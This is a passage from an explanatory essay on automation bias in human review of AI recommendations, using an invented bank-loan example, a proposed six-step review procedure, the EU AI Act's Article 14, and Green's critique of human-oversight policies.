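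Accuracy improves when the AI and human reviewers each decide the cases they are better at judging. In an invented example, a bank's AI is confident about 600 of 1,000 loan applications. It is right on 95% of these, while officers who see its estimates are right on 88%. On the other 400, the AI is right 60% of the time and the officers 70%.

| Who decides | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Officers decide every application | 808 |
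| AI decides every application | 810 |
| AI decides the 600, officers the 400 | 850 |

Selective automation also makes structured aids more useful on the cases that remain. The AI in this example is right 81% of the time overall, so an aid with a break-even point of 82% would barely be worth using on every application. The same aid would clearly help on the 400 uncertain applications, where the AI is right only 60% of the time. Errors are also more common among these applications, and people are less likely to miss errors when they are common.

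The drawback is that nobody reviews the 600 automated decisions, 30 of which are wrong. Officers would have made 72 mistakes on the same applications, but the AI's 30 may be concentrated in particular groups. For example, if its training data included too few gig workers, it could repeatedly make confident errors about them. The bank would need to audit a random sample of automated decisions to detect such a pattern.

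The experiment used untrained participants and statements that were either true or false. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that people respond to a given estimate in the same way regardless of which other cases they see, but reviewers who handle only doubtful cases for months may respond differently.

### A procedure for the cases that people decide

The experiments and the research on risk instruments suggest a procedure with six steps. In the table, "tested" means researchers have tried the step with people using AI advice, whether or not it improved their decisions. "Inferred" means the step draws on evidence from a different kind of task.

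| Step | What happens at the bank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent first judgement | The officer records "approve" or "refuse" before seeing the AI's answer | Tested |
| 2. Evidence for each item | The officer enters the figure or document behind each answer on the checklist | Inferred |
| 3. Recommendation revealed | The AI's answer appears, with its confidence | Tested |
| 4. Reasons for agreeing or departing | The officer writes a sentence or two, whichever way she decides | Inferred |
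| 5. Assigned second reviewer | A colleague whom the bank selects decides disputed cases independently | Untested |
| 6. Results tracked per reviewer | The bank compares each officer's first and final answers with the right ones | Untested |

The evidence for requiring an independent first judgement is mixed, since forcing steps have reduced overreliance without clearly improving overall accuracy. The bank might still keep this step because first answers show which officers abandon good judgements and which ignore good advice.

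The idea of asking for evidence on each item comes from risk assessment and from cockpit research on people who tick boxes without looking. Risk evaluators rate the items before they reach an overall judgement. The bank could use the same order, because an officer who has already written "refuse" may look for evidence that supports it. None of the experiments described here compared the two orders.

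A system should show its confidence alongside each recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which automation bias tended to be greater when users were not shown how confident the system was in each case. The bias was also greater when a system recommended a specific action than when it only supported the user's analysis.

The requirement that officers give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation follows from the results on unequal effort, but those results concern typing a number, which is a different task from explaining a decision. Officers may soon paste in a stock sentence such as "Agrees with my assessment." Asking them to name the most important fact in the file would make that harder.

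The second reviewer should not see either earlier answer. The bank should choose her, because an officer who picks his own checker may pick someone who tends to agree with him. In the example with 400 uncertain applications, suppose officers are right 70% of the time on their own and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The officer and the AI will then disagree on 184 applications. If the second reviewer decides 70% of these correctly, accuracy across the 400 rises from 70% to about 74%. If she decides fewer than 61% correctly, the bank would do better to keep the officers' first answers. She should also check some cases on which the officer and the AI agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the 48 applications that both get wrong.

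Beck and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers with a range of attitudes to AI. A bank could apply this by pairing an officer who trusts AI with a second reviewer who doubts it. Such pairing would address attitudes more directly than a checklist does, but nobody has shown that the pairing works.

Tracking results is a slow way to measure overreliance. A loan officer who reviews 1,000 recommendations a year from an AI that is right 90% of the time will see about 100 wrong ones, enough to estimate her overreliance rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The bank also has to know which recommendations were wrong, but borrowers can take years to default, and if the bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether he would have repaid.

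No experiment described here tested the six steps together. They would take much longer than a quick approval, and officers might rush through them if a bank adopted them for every application. They make the most sense for the cases that remain after automation.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the company that supplies a system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

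The EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias and override the system, but it doesn't prescribe a judgement made before seeing the AI's recommendation, a checklist or a test with deliberately inserted errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that providers may treat the duty as merely one of notifying users. A notice would probably do little, since general warnings about AI error have had inconsistent effects.

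Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the law divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and controls the workload, training and incentives that affect it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the provision on oversight staff doesn't mention automation bias.

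A provider that wants to prove it took automation bias seriously might also add so many expressions of doubt that users reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. They want the technical standards that accompany the law to refer to current research on automation bias, and they read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce it. Showing that automation bias has occurred is hard, because a single wrong decision is not proof and an organisation needs a record of many decisions to find a pattern.

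Article 14 requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. When such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule protects people from false matches but does not help when the system misses a match.

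None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates, citing late technical standards and compliance that had become more burdensome than expected. It also relaxes the duty on organisations to ensure their staff's AI literacy, requiring them only to support its development.

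### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, yet the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

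Suppose a benefits agency buys software that makes 100 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, and caseworkers reject 30 of them. The other 70 become wrong decisions with a caseworker's name on them. The agency might not have adopted the software if it had been required to defend those 70 decisions as the software's own.

In a much graver case, Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that during the war in Gaza, Israeli military analysts often approved targets generated by an AI system called Lavender with minimal scrutiny, sometimes spending only seconds on each. They regard this as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, since the analysts may have had no reasonable chance to check the targets. The case still fits Green's concern, because humans formally approved the targets but their approval offered little protection.

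Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show why it is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal through a democratic process and could reject it.

People do sometimes catch the errors that matter, as staff at the child-maltreatment hotline did. This shows that oversight can work in one office with experienced staff, which is a good reason to test it elsewhere, but it isn't enough evidence for an agency to assume that its own staff will do as well.

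A stronger reply is that officials deciding without an algorithm often make errors too. Risk instruments predict reoffending better than unaided judgement, so refusing every system whose errors people can't reliably catch could make decisions worse. Green can accept this, because he proposes that agencies compare a system with unaided judgement before adopting it. The remaining disagreement is about delay, since a public review of every minor tool would be slow and agencies might keep using worse methods in the meantime.

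Under Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of Article 14, providers would have to show that their measures reduce automation bias, which would answer part of the objection. But careful review cannot correct every fault. If a court judges who will commit a crime using an instrument that predicts who will be arrested, an evaluator can follow all six steps correctly, agree with the score for good reasons, and still help the court make an unfair decision.
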